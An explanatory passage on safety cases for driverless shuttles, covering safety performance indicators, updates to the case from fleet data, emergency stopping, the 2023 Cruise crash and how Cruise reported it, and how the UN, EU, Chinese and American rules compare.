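A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measured quantity with a threshold, used to test in service whether a claim in the safety case still holds. The link to a claim distinguishes it from ordinary fleet statistics. If nobody can name the claim that a bad reading would undermine, the number is not an SPI. For the shuttles, with invented thresholds, the company could use these:

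| Claim | SPI | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 Performance limits | Pedestrians detected late or not at all, found by checking recordings | Fewer than 103 a week |
| 2.3 Mitigated risk condition | Share of emergency stopping manoeuvres that reach a safe place | At least 99% |
| 3.1 Operational risk | Share of downpours on weather radar that the shuttles failed to detect | At most 2% |
| 3.2 Human factors | Requests that an assistant starts on within 60 seconds | At least 95% |
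| 4.1 Safety management and culture | Door contacts in the logs that staff also reported | At least half |

The SPIs for claims 2.3 and 3.1 follow examples from Loba and colleagues, who use a lorry that must not drive in heavy snow.

Lagging indicators count harm, such as injury crashes, and leading indicators count events that may come before it. The shuttles need leading indicators because a small fleet has so few injury crashes that the company could take years to notice that their rate had doubled. Late detections are much more common, and at one per 500 km the fleet has about 84 a week. An alarm set at 103 a week would go off by chance about once a year, but if the true rate rose by half, it would have a 98% chance of going off within a week.

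TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting* recommends using leading and lagging indicators together. It warns that the link between leading indicators and greater risk is not yet established and can't be known before deployment.

### The European Commission's test

In October 2026 the European Commission presented evidence on this connection to the UN working group on automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it tested indicators on SHRP2, an American collection of recordings of volunteers' everyday driving, which included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The Commission measured how well each indicator distinguished crashes from normal driving. Distance headway, the gap to the vehicle in front, scored 0.883, and time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, scored 0.832.

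The score is the area under a curve that plots correct alarms against false ones. Given a randomly chosen crash and a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving, distance headway rates the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time. A coin toss would score 0.5, so both indicators do better than chance.

They would still be poor at predicting individual crashes. With a score of 0.88, a threshold that catches 80% of crashes would also trigger an alarm in roughly 20% of normal stretches. If one stretch in 100,000 contains a crash, only about one alarm in 25,000 is for a crash. The result also depends on how long before impact the measurement is taken, because the gap is bound to be short in the last second before a rear-end crash.

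An SPI doesn't need every alarm to be right, however, as long as the weekly number of alarms rises when the fleet becomes more dangerous and falls when it becomes safer. The test doesn't measure whether this happens, because it compares moments of driving, not fleets or software versions. It also used human drivers, who often crash because they follow too closely or look away. An automated car that passes a stopped school bus may have nothing in front of it, so both indicators would show no problem. The Commission plans to extend the analysis to more datasets and to collect data in the field.

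A July 2026 proposal for the UNECE guidance would have added a list of industry documents on such measures, including SAE J3237, which covers metrics for the driving task. The list would give manufacturers a common vocabulary, but they would still have to link each measure to a claim.

### Safety cases that update with operating data

A dynamic safety case uses data from the fleet to update its argument. If there are more than 103 late detections in a week, the software that holds the case marks claim 2.2 as doubtful and alerts an engineer, who can act before the annual review.

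Loba and colleagues distinguish updates by how much of the argument they change. After a breach, the company looks for the root cause. It may find that the threshold rested on a wrong assumption and recalibrate it. Loba and colleagues expect this to happen often in the early months of a service. If the fault is in the system, the company may narrow the ODD or change a sensor, and then has to restructure the argument. The breach may also reveal a gap in the template the company used to build the case, in which case other projects that use the template need the correction too.

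Recalibration is the easiest of these to abuse. If late detections reach 110, someone can quickly raise the threshold to 120 and attribute the rise to an unusually sunny autumn. The company should put any looser threshold through the same review as new software.

Frequent updates also make it hard for an assessor to know what to assess. If the company releases software every two weeks and a review takes six, the report describes a vehicle three releases old. Small changes can also add up. Suppose each release may miss at most 3% more pedestrians than the one before, and ten in a row each miss 2% more. Every release passes, but the tenth misses 22% more pedestrians than the version the assessor approved.

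One workable approach is to let measurements update automatically but require a person to approve any change to a claim, a threshold or an assumption. The company would keep a fixed copy of the last version of the case that the assessor approved, compare every release with it, and send the assessor the differences. The assessor could set limits in advance, such as 5% more misses than in the approved version, and step in only when a release exceeds them.

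### How regulators deal with updates

The UN rules require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles after deployment and report to the authorities, and some of the reporting rules refer back to the safety case. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a revision of the guidance includes, as an example of a reportable failure, an automated vehicle that does not reach a safe state in the way its safety case describes. The revision drops provisions about the choice of stopping place, and the group postponed the question of collisions to which that choice contributed. The work list for the next phase also includes "system updates and thresholds", leading metrics and the monitoring rules.

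In the United States, NHTSA deals with change through its exemptions. A vehicle that doesn't meet every federal safety standard, such as a shuttle without a steering wheel, needs an exemption before commercial deployment. NHTSA used to fix any terms it attached to an exemption for the life of the vehicle. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), a notice of 31 July, explains that fixed terms suit automated vehicles badly because their abilities and ODDs change so much. The exemption now carries a permanent condition that keeps the vehicles under oversight, and a separate operational authorisation sets out what they may do. NHTSA issues the first authorisation with the exemption and can revise it later, at the manufacturer's request or when a safety problem appears.

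For the shuttles, the first authorisation might cover the town routes in daylight, and a later one the evening service. A safety case grows in the same way, but the notice doesn't specify what evidence would justify a wider authorisation. The law requires public comment before NHTSA grants the exemption, but the notice describes no such step for later authorisations. The public could therefore comment on a small daytime service and then get a much larger one.

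The scheme also covers only vehicles that need an exemption. NHTSA told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it does not approve new vehicle systems in advance and that manufacturers certify their own compliance. For other vehicles, it relies on crash reports, investigations and recalls. Companies reported 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems between June and the end of 2025. Crash reports can't reveal a fault like the one with the school buses until a vehicle hits someone.

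In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed to the UN's informal group on artificial intelligence that authorities should mainly check how manufacturers manage AI, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. Each manufacturer would run an AI management system covering its data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring in service. Authorities would regulate AI through these processes instead of product-specific tests, and would not have to approve each model update again. The proposal draws on ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how organisations of any size or type manage AI, according to ANSI's *INCITS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024).

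The best argument for the proposal is that fixes reach the road sooner. If Waymo had needed a new approval that took six weeks, its school-bus fix would have started rolling out in mid-December instead of early November. Authorities would also struggle to examine every release from every manufacturer, and might approve most of them without reading them.

But the recall also shows the proposal's weakness. An auditor would probably have approved of Waymo's monitoring, urgent fixes and staged releases, but the August release still contained the fault.

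The two approaches would work better together. An authority could accept an update based on the audited process if the update stays within limits agreed at approval. It could ask for new evidence if the update changes the ODD, replaces a sensor, or affects a claim about children, crossings or emergency vehicles. Under that rule, the August release would have needed a closer look only if somebody had traced the new predictions to the school buses, so the authority should also audit how well a company traces its changes. The proposal is at an early stage. The group's agreed tasks are a literature review and guidance on best practices, and the group will consider further work only after finishing them.

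## Emergency management

However carefully a company checks its updates, one of its shuttles will some day hit a person, catch fire or stop in a bad place. Emergency management is what happens once prevention has failed. It supports claim 3.3 in the shuttles' skeleton, that staff and emergency services can limit the harm, and it involves three things that different people control:

- **The vehicle's own fallback** takes seconds. The shuttle brakes and its software chooses where to come to rest, usually before anybody in the control room has looked at a screen.
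- **The operator's response** takes minutes or hours. Assistants talk to the passengers and call an ambulance, and the company sends staff, saves the data and informs the regulator.
- **Cooperation with police, fire and ambulance crews** lasts as long as the crews need it. They command the scene, so the shuttle has to obey their signals and the operator has to answer their calls.

A company can do one of these well and another badly. For example, a shuttle with a brake fault may stop smoothly but block the gates of a fire station.

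### Where a vehicle comes to rest

Claim 2.3 in the skeleton requires a shuttle to reach a mitigated risk condition when it cannot safely continue. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020) defined this condition in January as a state that minimises the likelihood of a collision. By June the definition had become a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The later wording is more realistic, because a vehicle with failing steering may be unable to reach a good place to stop. But both definitions concern collisions, and a stationary vehicle can also do harm by blocking an ambulance.

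The UN rules specify when a vehicle must reach a minimal risk condition, but not how or where. UNECE's proposed guidance calls for a full stop with the parking brake on, and perhaps hazard lights. Its examples include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking space. This gives manufacturers useful freedom, but stopping in a fast lane and stopping in a parking bay can both count as success.

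The reporting rules have the same gap. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the engineering association SAE pointed out in April 2026 that a manufacturer need not report a vehicle that reaches a mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place, or one that comes into conflict with other traffic on the way there. The regulation does not define an unsafe place. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that Britain, in a paper for the October session, listed the definition of the condition, the risk assessment and the duties after a stop among its open questions. The regulation is still a draft. The United Nations (2026) will consider it adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object within six months of 30 July 2026.

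### A stop that endangers other people

Suppose a shuttle's steering motor starts to overheat 300 metres from a lay-by. The shuttle can creep there at 15 km/h, which takes 72 seconds, or stop in its lane and wait 20 minutes for a recovery truck. Suppose also that creeping to the lay-by carries a 1 in 50,000 chance of an injury crash, and that each driver who has to pull out round the stopped shuttle has a 1 in a million chance of one.

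At rush hour, with 600 vehicles an hour behind it, the stopped shuttle forces 200 drivers to pull out to pass. The chance of an injury crash is then about 1 in 5,000, ten times the risk of creeping. Late on a Sunday, with six vehicles an hour, only two drivers pull out and the chance is 1 in 500,000, a tenth of the risk of creeping. Software that always stops at once would therefore be safer than creeping only when traffic is light. An SUV crashed while passing a stranded Waymo on US 101, so this kind of risk is real.

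Some places make the choice harder:

In a tunnel, drivers behind a stopped shuttle may have no way round, and the radio link to the control room may fail. If the battery is smoking, everyone nearby breathes the smoke. A shuttle that can still move should usually drive out before it stops, and no shuttle should enter with an active fault warning. If a shuttle cannot move, passengers need recorded instructions that work without a connection.

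If a shuttle gets stuck on a level crossing, help may not arrive in time. If the warning lights start 30 seconds before a train arrives, a control room that starts on requests within 60 seconds would be too late, and the train probably could not stop either. The shuttle should therefore wait until there is room for its whole length on the far side, and it should be designed to keep enough power after a fault to roll clear. If it still gets stuck, it has to open its doors and tell people to leave at once, while the control room calls the railway signaller.

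A shuttle that stops in front of a fire engine protects its passengers from a collision but delays the crew. It has to recognise the siren early enough to move aside. Police directions can cause a similar problem by sending a vehicle outside its operational design domain. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) discusses this problem for driverless lorries that officers divert from a freeway, and suggests that a lorry may need to go to a minimal risk condition. That lorry could then block the diversion.

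The shuttle must not move while a person is underneath it, even if it is blocking the whole street. Clearing the lane normally helps other road users, but here it could kill the person.

### The Cruise crash

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in a Nissan struck a woman in a crosswalk at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco. She had entered against a red light and paused in the road. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her too, then pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath.

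Cruise later explained that its car had misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact. The car therefore pulled over, which would have been reasonable after an ordinary side impact because it gets a damaged car out of traffic. A remote assistant could hardly have prevented the manoeuvre, because even at walking pace the car would have covered the 20 feet in less than five seconds.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated what the company did next, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission. Support staff reached the scene within 15 minutes. One contractor saw blood and skin two to three car lengths behind the car and took photographs showing how far the car had travelled. According to Cruise's notes, one remote assistant had seen and heard "the bumps", and another had seen the car pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either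 assistant.

Little of this reached the people who were deciding what to tell the public. Somebody told the contractor to bring his phone to a Cruise facility instead of uploading the pictures to the usual channel, and he thought this was to protect the woman's privacy. The pictures were in the incident database by 2:23 a.m. The full 45-second video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the system did not notify anyone until 6:28. Meanwhile, the communications team had drafted a statement telling reporters that the car stopped immediately after the impact. At 3:45 a.m., an engineer posted in the company's emergency chat channel that the car had dragged the woman.

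More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials on 3 October. At meetings with the mayor's office, NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), Cruise staff played or tried to play the full video, but did not mention the dragging. They expected officials to notice it and ask about it. Only one of the video's nine camera views showed the dragging, and there was no sound. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly.

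Cruise employees pointed out that NHTSA received a copy of the full video within hours, and that they had fully discussed the dragging with the city's police, fire and transport departments. But reporters saw only a clip that ended before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian, and Cruise did not correct its public account after it had the full video.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit. It complained that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November to make them stay still after such a collision. Smart Cities Dive reported the following January that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had also opened investigations.

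Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof that Cruise meant to mislead them. The firm interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents, but it did not interview the regulators. It also could not establish which video the DMV had seen. Smith (2024) notes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the firm's clients included GM as well as Cruise, and that the report does not cover GM's internal discussions. Readers therefore can't tell whether GM, as Cruise's owner, influenced the response.

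Later events make the finding about intent look weaker. In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000. It had already agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA over incomplete crash reports and $112,500 to the utilities commission. These penalties, about $2.1 million in total, mattered far less to the company than losing its permit. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

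Three kinds of failure contributed, and each needs a different remedy:

| Failure | What went wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The car misjudged the collision and pulled over with a person underneath | Stay still after hitting a person, and test with a dummy under the car |
| Operational | Observations from the scene and the control room did not reach decision-makers, and the video alert came four hours late | One person who collects every account, and automatic alerts for crash video |
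| Organisational | Leaders concentrated on news stories that blamed Cruise for the first impact, and let a video replace an explanation | A duty to state every known fact, including those that hurt the company |

The recall addressed only the technical failure. Cruise had a response playbook for its most serious incidents, but at least one employee said that staff abandoned it that night because it took too much manual work. Citing such a playbook in a safety case shows that the company can write one, but not that 200 people can use it at midnight, which depends on practice as well as safety culture.

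### When many vehicles stop together

A company can plan for one stranded car with one recovery crew, but power cuts and network failures affect many cars at once.

In August 2023, about ten Cruise cars stopped in San Francisco's North Beach district and blocked traffic. Cruise blamed a music festival for overloading mobile networks. By then, the city's fire department had recorded more than 50 cases that year of driverless cars getting in its way.

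A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 affected about 130,000 customers and darkened traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant for confirmation first. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog and added to the congestion. It suspended the service, and later said it would give its cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively, and would update its emergency plans.

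The 7,000 crossings are good evidence that the cars could handle a dark junction, but weak evidence about how the fleet as a whole would affect traffic. If 1% of the crossings had ended in a long wait, cars would have blocked junctions 70 times. Other drivers were already struggling to get through, so each stop was also more disruptive than it would have been on a normal day.

If the shuttles lose the mobile network, they should not stop where they are, because they can drive without a remote assistant. Each shuttle could drive on to a stopping place whose location is stored on board, open its doors and wait. At an average of 20 km/h, it would reach a stopping place 300 metres away in 54 seconds. Towing would be too slow to replace this, because one recovery truck that needs half an hour per shuttle would take ten hours to clear all twenty.

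### NHTSA's letter and what followed

On 8 July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wrote to the developers of driverless systems about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. His letter (NHTSA, 2026) described vehicles that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases.

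That is the ISO 21448 term for a performance limit, so the letter places the problem under both the manufacturer's claim 2.2 and the operator's claim about emergencies. An operator can't make up for a shuttle that doesn't respond to flares by training its telephone staff.

Morrison promised meetings by the end of the month to hear the developers' solutions, and warned that NHTSA would use its enforcement powers against those that did not address significant safety concerns. But Fischer notes that Morrison named no company and set no performance standard. Morrison also gave no count of incidents, so outsiders can't tell whether interference was growing faster than the fleets. NHTSA's press release on the letter, *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, listed steps the agency was taking to ease the rules for developers.

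On 30 July NHTSA let Zoox, a robotaxi company, deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the agency's planned voluntary guidance may include chapters on interactions with emergency responders, behaviour after a crash, and work zones.

Kevin Mullin, a Democratic congressman from California, introduced a bill that would go further. As Fischer describes it, companies would have to:

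- give every fire and police service in their area a guide to handling the vehicles, and update it within five days of a material change;
- run an emergency hotline at all hours with a 30-second response standard;
- keep vehicles out of an emergency area for up to 72 hours, starting within two minutes of an official notice.

NHTSA would also have to set minimum performance standards within two years, and could impose civil penalties on companies that broke the rules.

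These deadlines are easier to check than anything in the letter. If responders had to join the shuttles' ordinary queue, about 5% of their calls would wait more than 30 seconds, so hotline calls need priority. A shuttle averaging 20 km/h covers about 670 metres in two minutes, so it could enter a fire scene several streets away without breaking the two-minute rule, and it still has to recognise the scene for itself.

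The problem continued into November, when California banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after one incident involving the police and another in a construction zone. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that on 6 November a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. The DMV called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard" and will keep the ban until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. California's power to suspend a service has so far been a stronger check than the federal letter.

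### What the safety case should show

The shuttles' emergency claims should cover everything from the first contact to the decision to resume service. The times below are invented.

| Subject | Claim | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Crash detection | A shuttle detects any collision with a person, even when its cameras lose sight of them | Tests with dummies from every side, and pressure sensors in the bumpers and underbody |
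| People nearby | After a crash it stays still, warns traffic and lets passengers out away from moving vehicles | Closed-road tests, including one with no radio link |
| Contact with responders | A trained person answers the number on the door within 30 seconds | Unannounced calls by fire crews at all hours |
| Towing | A crew can move an empty shuttle within 15 minutes without the company's staff | Timed exercises with the local fire service |
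| Restart | Somebody other than the dispatcher authorises it, after establishing the cause | Records of refused restarts |
| Data | Recording continues until the shuttle has finally stopped, and nobody can overwrite it | Recovery of complete files after test crashes |
| Reporting | The first report gives all known facts, and later ones correct its errors | Comparison of reports with logs by an outsider |

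The claim about recording matters because Cruise's staff relied that night on a 14-second video that left out the dragging. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Safety Monitoring Framework* recommends that companies report injury collisions to the regulator immediately, which would set off a coordinated response by police, the regulator and independent investigators. Early reports will contain mistakes, so staff need permission to write "we don't know yet" and a deadline for filling in the answer.

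Restarting a whole fleet needs a stricter rule than restarting one shuttle. After a network failure, the company should first show that the connection is stable, then release two or three shuttles and wait before releasing the rest. If it releases all twenty at once, a second network failure would strand them all again.

A drill could refute the claim that after a moving shuttle hits a person, it does not move again until somebody at the scene confirms that nobody is underneath. On a closed road, the company could use a second vehicle to throw a dummy into the shuttle's path, as the Nissan did with the woman in San Francisco. Some runs should hide the dummy from the cameras, take place in the dark or cut the radio link. In others, a supervisor could telephone the assistant, complain about the traffic jam and ask for the lane to be cleared. The assistant should not know that it is a drill.

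A single run in which the shuttle rolls forward, or the assistant sends it on, would refute the claim. The company would need 299 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the shuttle stays put at least 99% of the time. It could do that many runs with the shuttle's software on a test track, but not with assistants, who would soon recognise the drill. The company could instead take the decision away from assistants by making the shuttle reject every remote command to move until somebody at the scene has turned a key.

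## Compliance with standards and law

Technical compliance means a system meets the laws and standards that apply to it. The shuttle company can't operate without it, and the skeleton safety case records it beside the tree of claims. But a vehicle can comply without being safe. The UN rules don't mandate any particular technology, so the company could comply with them even if it left out the key switch that holds a shuttle still after a crash.

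### From "meets the standard" to "is safe"

To argue that a shuttle is safe because it meets a standard, a safety case must show that the standard covers the hazards that matter, sets strict enough limits and suits this kind of system. It must also show that the developer applied the standard correctly and that somebody competent checked this.

Standards do not cover every hazard. Waymo's cars broke traffic law in 2025 by driving past stopped school buses, but no federal vehicle standard tests how a driverless car behaves near a school bus. Sidley noted in March 2026 that the United States had no federal regulation on automated driving. Rules also lag behind known hazards. Driverless fleets have blocked streets since at least 2023, but the European Commission did not propose until October 2026 that the UN rules call for a recovery plan for fleet-level failures, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

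A standard can also suit one kind of vehicle and not another. The American brake standard for cars and light trucks, FMVSS No. 135, dates from 1995 and requires a foot pedal. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a proposal to drop the pedal requirement for vehicles without manual controls. Testers would measure these vehicles' stopping distance from the moment the automated driving system (ADS) sends the braking command, instead of from the moment a foot applies force to the pedal.

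NHTSA regards the two measurements as equivalent, which is reasonable for judging brakes. But neither includes the time it takes to decide to brake. No federal standard covers this for an ADS, although the driving test covers some of it for human drivers. A shuttle can therefore pass the brake test even if it takes an extra second to recognise a pedestrian, during which it travels another 11 metres at 40 km/h.

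Developers can also apply a suitable standard wrongly. Suppose the company's brake supplier copies the ISO 26262 rating for weak braking from a minibus, whose driver could compensate by pressing the pedal harder. The supplier then develops the brakes to level B, although a driverless shuttle needs level D. The documents are complete and consistent, so an auditor will find the mistake only by checking whether the rating assumes a driver.

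A product can pass an official test and still fail to comply in normal use. Until 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official emissions test and ran the full emission controls only during it. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. A driverless shuttle could also pass a test and then perform worse on the road, without anyone meaning to cheat, if its developers had trained it on scenarios much like those in the test.

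If the company were 90% sure of each premise, and its doubts were independent, it could be only about 66% sure of all four.

### Exact rules and broad goals

FMVSS No. 135 currently requires a parking brake that works by friction and can hold the vehicle for five minutes on a 20% slope, facing up or down. The friction rule is prescriptive because it specifies the design, while the slope rule specifies only a result. An inspector can easily check either one, but the friction rule is outdated, and NHTSA proposes to drop it and keep the slope test.

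The UN rules are far less specific. One requirement, which Sidley quotes from the draft, is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". This goal applies to every street and every technology, including future ones. But no test can show that a system meets it, so the manufacturer has to argue that its system does, and the authority has to judge the argument. The approach also fits American law badly, because federal vehicle standards must be specific and objective.

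Exact rules work best where everyone must do the same thing. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) reports a proposal to require cyan for the optional lamps that mark automated vehicles. Another colour might have worked as well, but police officers need all the lamps to match.

Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, told NHTSA that comparing an ADS with a competent and careful driver isn't enough without objective criteria. It also warned that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" without independent evaluation. In its December 2024 survey of American adults, 59% strongly supported and 20% somewhat supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles, which would show whether a vehicle detects and responds to people, vehicles and objects as well as a human driver does.

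This is a good idea, provided the test supplements the safety case. A manufacturer couldn't use its safety case to excuse a failed vision test, and the safety case would cover what the test leaves out. The testers would have to keep changing the scenarios, though, or developers would train for them.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, WP.29, UNECE's vehicle forum, adopted two sets of rules for automated driving because two treaties govern the subject. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, in which an authority approves a vehicle type before sale and other countries that apply the regulation recognise the approval. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes countries without such approvals, notably the United States.

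Both rely on four sources of evidence. For the shuttles, an auditor would examine the manufacturer's safety management system (SMS), which shows whether the company can find and fix problems. The authority would evaluate the safety case, which argues that the shuttle is safe enough by the UN's standard. Results from simulation, test tracks and public roads would support the case. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the manufacturer also has to show that its test methods are credible. The authority may run its own confirmatory tests.

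In-service reporting starts once the shuttles carry passengers. As Consumer Reports describes the draft, manufacturers notify the authority of critical occurrences promptly, significant ones soon afterwards, and wider trends periodically. If late detections of pedestrians doubled, the authority should learn of it from these reports, because the original test results would not show the change.

The draft set no quantitative performance requirements, according to Sidley. Two authorities could therefore reasonably disagree about the same safety case, and under the 1958 agreement the stricter country would still have to recognise the other's approval. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Switzerland asked in January 2026 whether the rules on an authority's competence also apply to authorities that receive approvals from abroad. Britain's representative replied that they apply only to the authority that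 grants the approval. A manufacturer can therefore look for a lenient authority, and the country where the shuttles run may have nobody qualified to question the approval.

A UN workshop, open to governments and industry, aims to have the rules implemented uniformly. It first met on 15 October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and runs until November 2028, but it can only recommend changes.

In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the June vote. Regulation No. 185 will take longer, because the six-month period for objections began on 30 July 2026 and the regulation can't take effect until it ends, in late January 2027 at the earliest. According to the United Nations, the regulation won't then bind a country that has objected or given notice that it won't apply it yet.

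GTR No. 26 has no such waiting period, but it doesn't bind manufacturers until a country puts it into national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each member is expected to start that process and must give the forum written reasons if it can't adopt the text. Sidley thinks the United States "almost certainly will not" adopt it.

The guidance document should help authorities assess safety cases consistently, but they may have to decide their first applications before it is final. A workshop dealt with nearly 60 requested changes in July 2026, and the revised draft was due to go to WP.29 in November for adoption in March 2027, which may be after the regulation takes effect. Under a clarification that UNECE's working group considered, the guidance would not add or limit requirements, and its examples would not be compulsory. Authorities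 would assess each safety case on its own merits. This approach suits a field with many workable designs, but it gives a cautious authority little to cite when it refuses an application.

### Requirements that nobody has to check

Britain compared the regulation's requirements with its provisions for assessing them and found that some requirements have no specific assessment provision, and some assessment provisions correspond to no requirement. Elsewhere the two overlap but differ in wording, or have no direct link. GlobalAutoRegs summarises the British paper, which went to the Sydney session in October 2026.

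An authority could approve a vehicle without checking a requirement that has no assessment provision. Disputes arise when an assessment has no requirement behind it, because a manufacturer that fails can reply that it has broken no rule. Britain asked whether to keep the assessment section, align it with the requirements, simplify it, remove it or merge it into the other sections. Removing it would end the contradictions but leave authorities dependent on non-binding guidance. Aligning it with the requirements would take longer but would be safer than removing it.

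Britain and its approval authority, VCA, also raised the question of approving an ADS as a separate unit, as authorities already do with tyres and lamps. A developer could then pass one assessment and sell its system to several vehicle makers. The British paper acknowledges that the requirements are hard to split, companies might withhold information from each other, and legal responsibility could become unclear. A detector that works on the roof of a van may also miss a child when mounted on the lower roof of a shuttle, so the paper suggests that the system should still be validated in the vehicle.

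### The EU, China and the United States

| Rules | Who decides before sale | What the rules specify most closely | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Approval authority | The manufacturer's processes, safety case and reporting | End of January 2027 at the earliest |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Approval authority | Uses covered, traffic scenarios and how to assess tests | In force since September 2022 |
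| China's GB 44721:2026 | Government approval | Among other things, where a vehicle stops after a failure | New types from July 2027, all types from July 2028 |
| American federal standards | The manufacturer, which certifies its own vehicles | Brakes, lights and other equipment | In force, with changes under way |

The EU's rules give authorities more criteria to apply than the UN's do. The European Commission set parameters for the traffic scenarios that manufacturers and authorities must use, and criteria for assessing simulation results. The 2022 text, which the Commission has since amended, covers only vehicles in a predefined area, vehicles on a fixed route between two points, and automated parking in predefined car parks. It would cover the shuttles but not a private car that drives itself anywhere. Member states keep the right to regulate how approved vehicles operate in traffic.

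A company can't reuse a safety case chapter under a different standard or law just because the title matches. BSI's British specification puts performance limits under system safety, whereas the EU regulation defines operational safety to include missed detections and the effects of fog or sunlight. A company that gave the EU its British chapter on operational safety would therefore leave out performance limits, such as failing to detect a woman in a dark coat.

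China published its mandatory standard on 30 July 2026. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reports in *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) that the national rules build on the GTR and add more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. A Level 3 system drives itself but needs a fallback user, while a Level 4 system does not need one within its ODD.

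The Chinese rules on stopping are much more definite than the UN's. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, if a fallback user fails to take over, a Level 3 car must aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic, and must be able to change lanes to get there. It may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. For Level 4, the stopping place also depends on how severe the failure is. An inspector can test this by starting a manoeuvre in the middle lane of a track and checking where the car stops.

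But a definite rule can be wrong in a particular case. A rule based on the severity of the failure would probably send the shuttle with the overheating steering motor to the lay-by even late on a Sunday, when stopping at once would be safer.

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA investigates afterwards. This gets vehicles onto the road sooner, but a hazard that no standard covers can reach the public before anyone outside the company has examined it.

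A vehicle that can't meet a standard needs an exemption. Zoox's robotaxi, which has no steering wheel or pedals, received one on 30 July 2026. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*, Zoox is the first company to receive such an exemption, and its exemption comes with enhanced NHTSA oversight.

One ground for a federal exemption is that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as vehicles that comply. Since a pedal would make a robotaxi more dangerous, refusing every exemption would put compliance ahead of safety. Consumer Reports objects that broad findings of "overall safety" could replace standards that NHTSA can enforce and reduce transparency. The objection is sound if the reasoning stays private, but publishing a safety case with the exemption would answer much of it. The exemption process also focuses on the wrong feature. Zoox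 had to apply because its vehicle lacks a pedal, but the same driving software in a car with a pedal would need no exemption.

On 26 June 2026, two days after the UN vote, NHTSA withdrew its proposal for AV STEP, the most developed American plan for having outsiders check a company's safety claims. Under this voluntary programme, companies that reported to NHTSA and disclosed information to the public could have received exemptions. Crowell & Moring reports that NHTSA expected few companies to join. Manufacturers thought the reporting burden outweighed the benefit, while the National Safety Council, a safety charity, wanted it to be mandatory. Commenters also raised concerns about the independent assessors the programme relied on.

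NHTSA is now preparing voluntary guidance to replace its 2017 edition. NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* says the agency will issue drafts chapter by chapter and then combine them. Besides a chapter on SMS, the agency has suggested others on the safety case, remote assistance, crashworthiness and fleet maintenance. It also began a three-year, $5 million project with an arm of the engineering association SAE to develop performance standards. Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety, a campaign group, replied that these standards should not replace binding federal rules.

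Congress may make safety cases compulsory for lorries first. A transport bill that a House committee approved in the spring would require safety cases for autonomous lorries, according to the Eno Center. Manufacturers would lead the work on the safety cases, and the bill sets no federal safety standard for them to meet.

### UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083

A company can use either of these voluntary documents under any of the four regimes. UL 4600, whose third edition appeared in March 2023, is close to a checklist for an entire safety case. It lists topics for the case to address, including hazards, sensors, machine learning, people near the vehicle and maintenance, along with common mistakes in each. The case must address some of these topics and may omit others only with a written reason. UL 4600 also requires an independent assessment, although the assessor may work for the same company.

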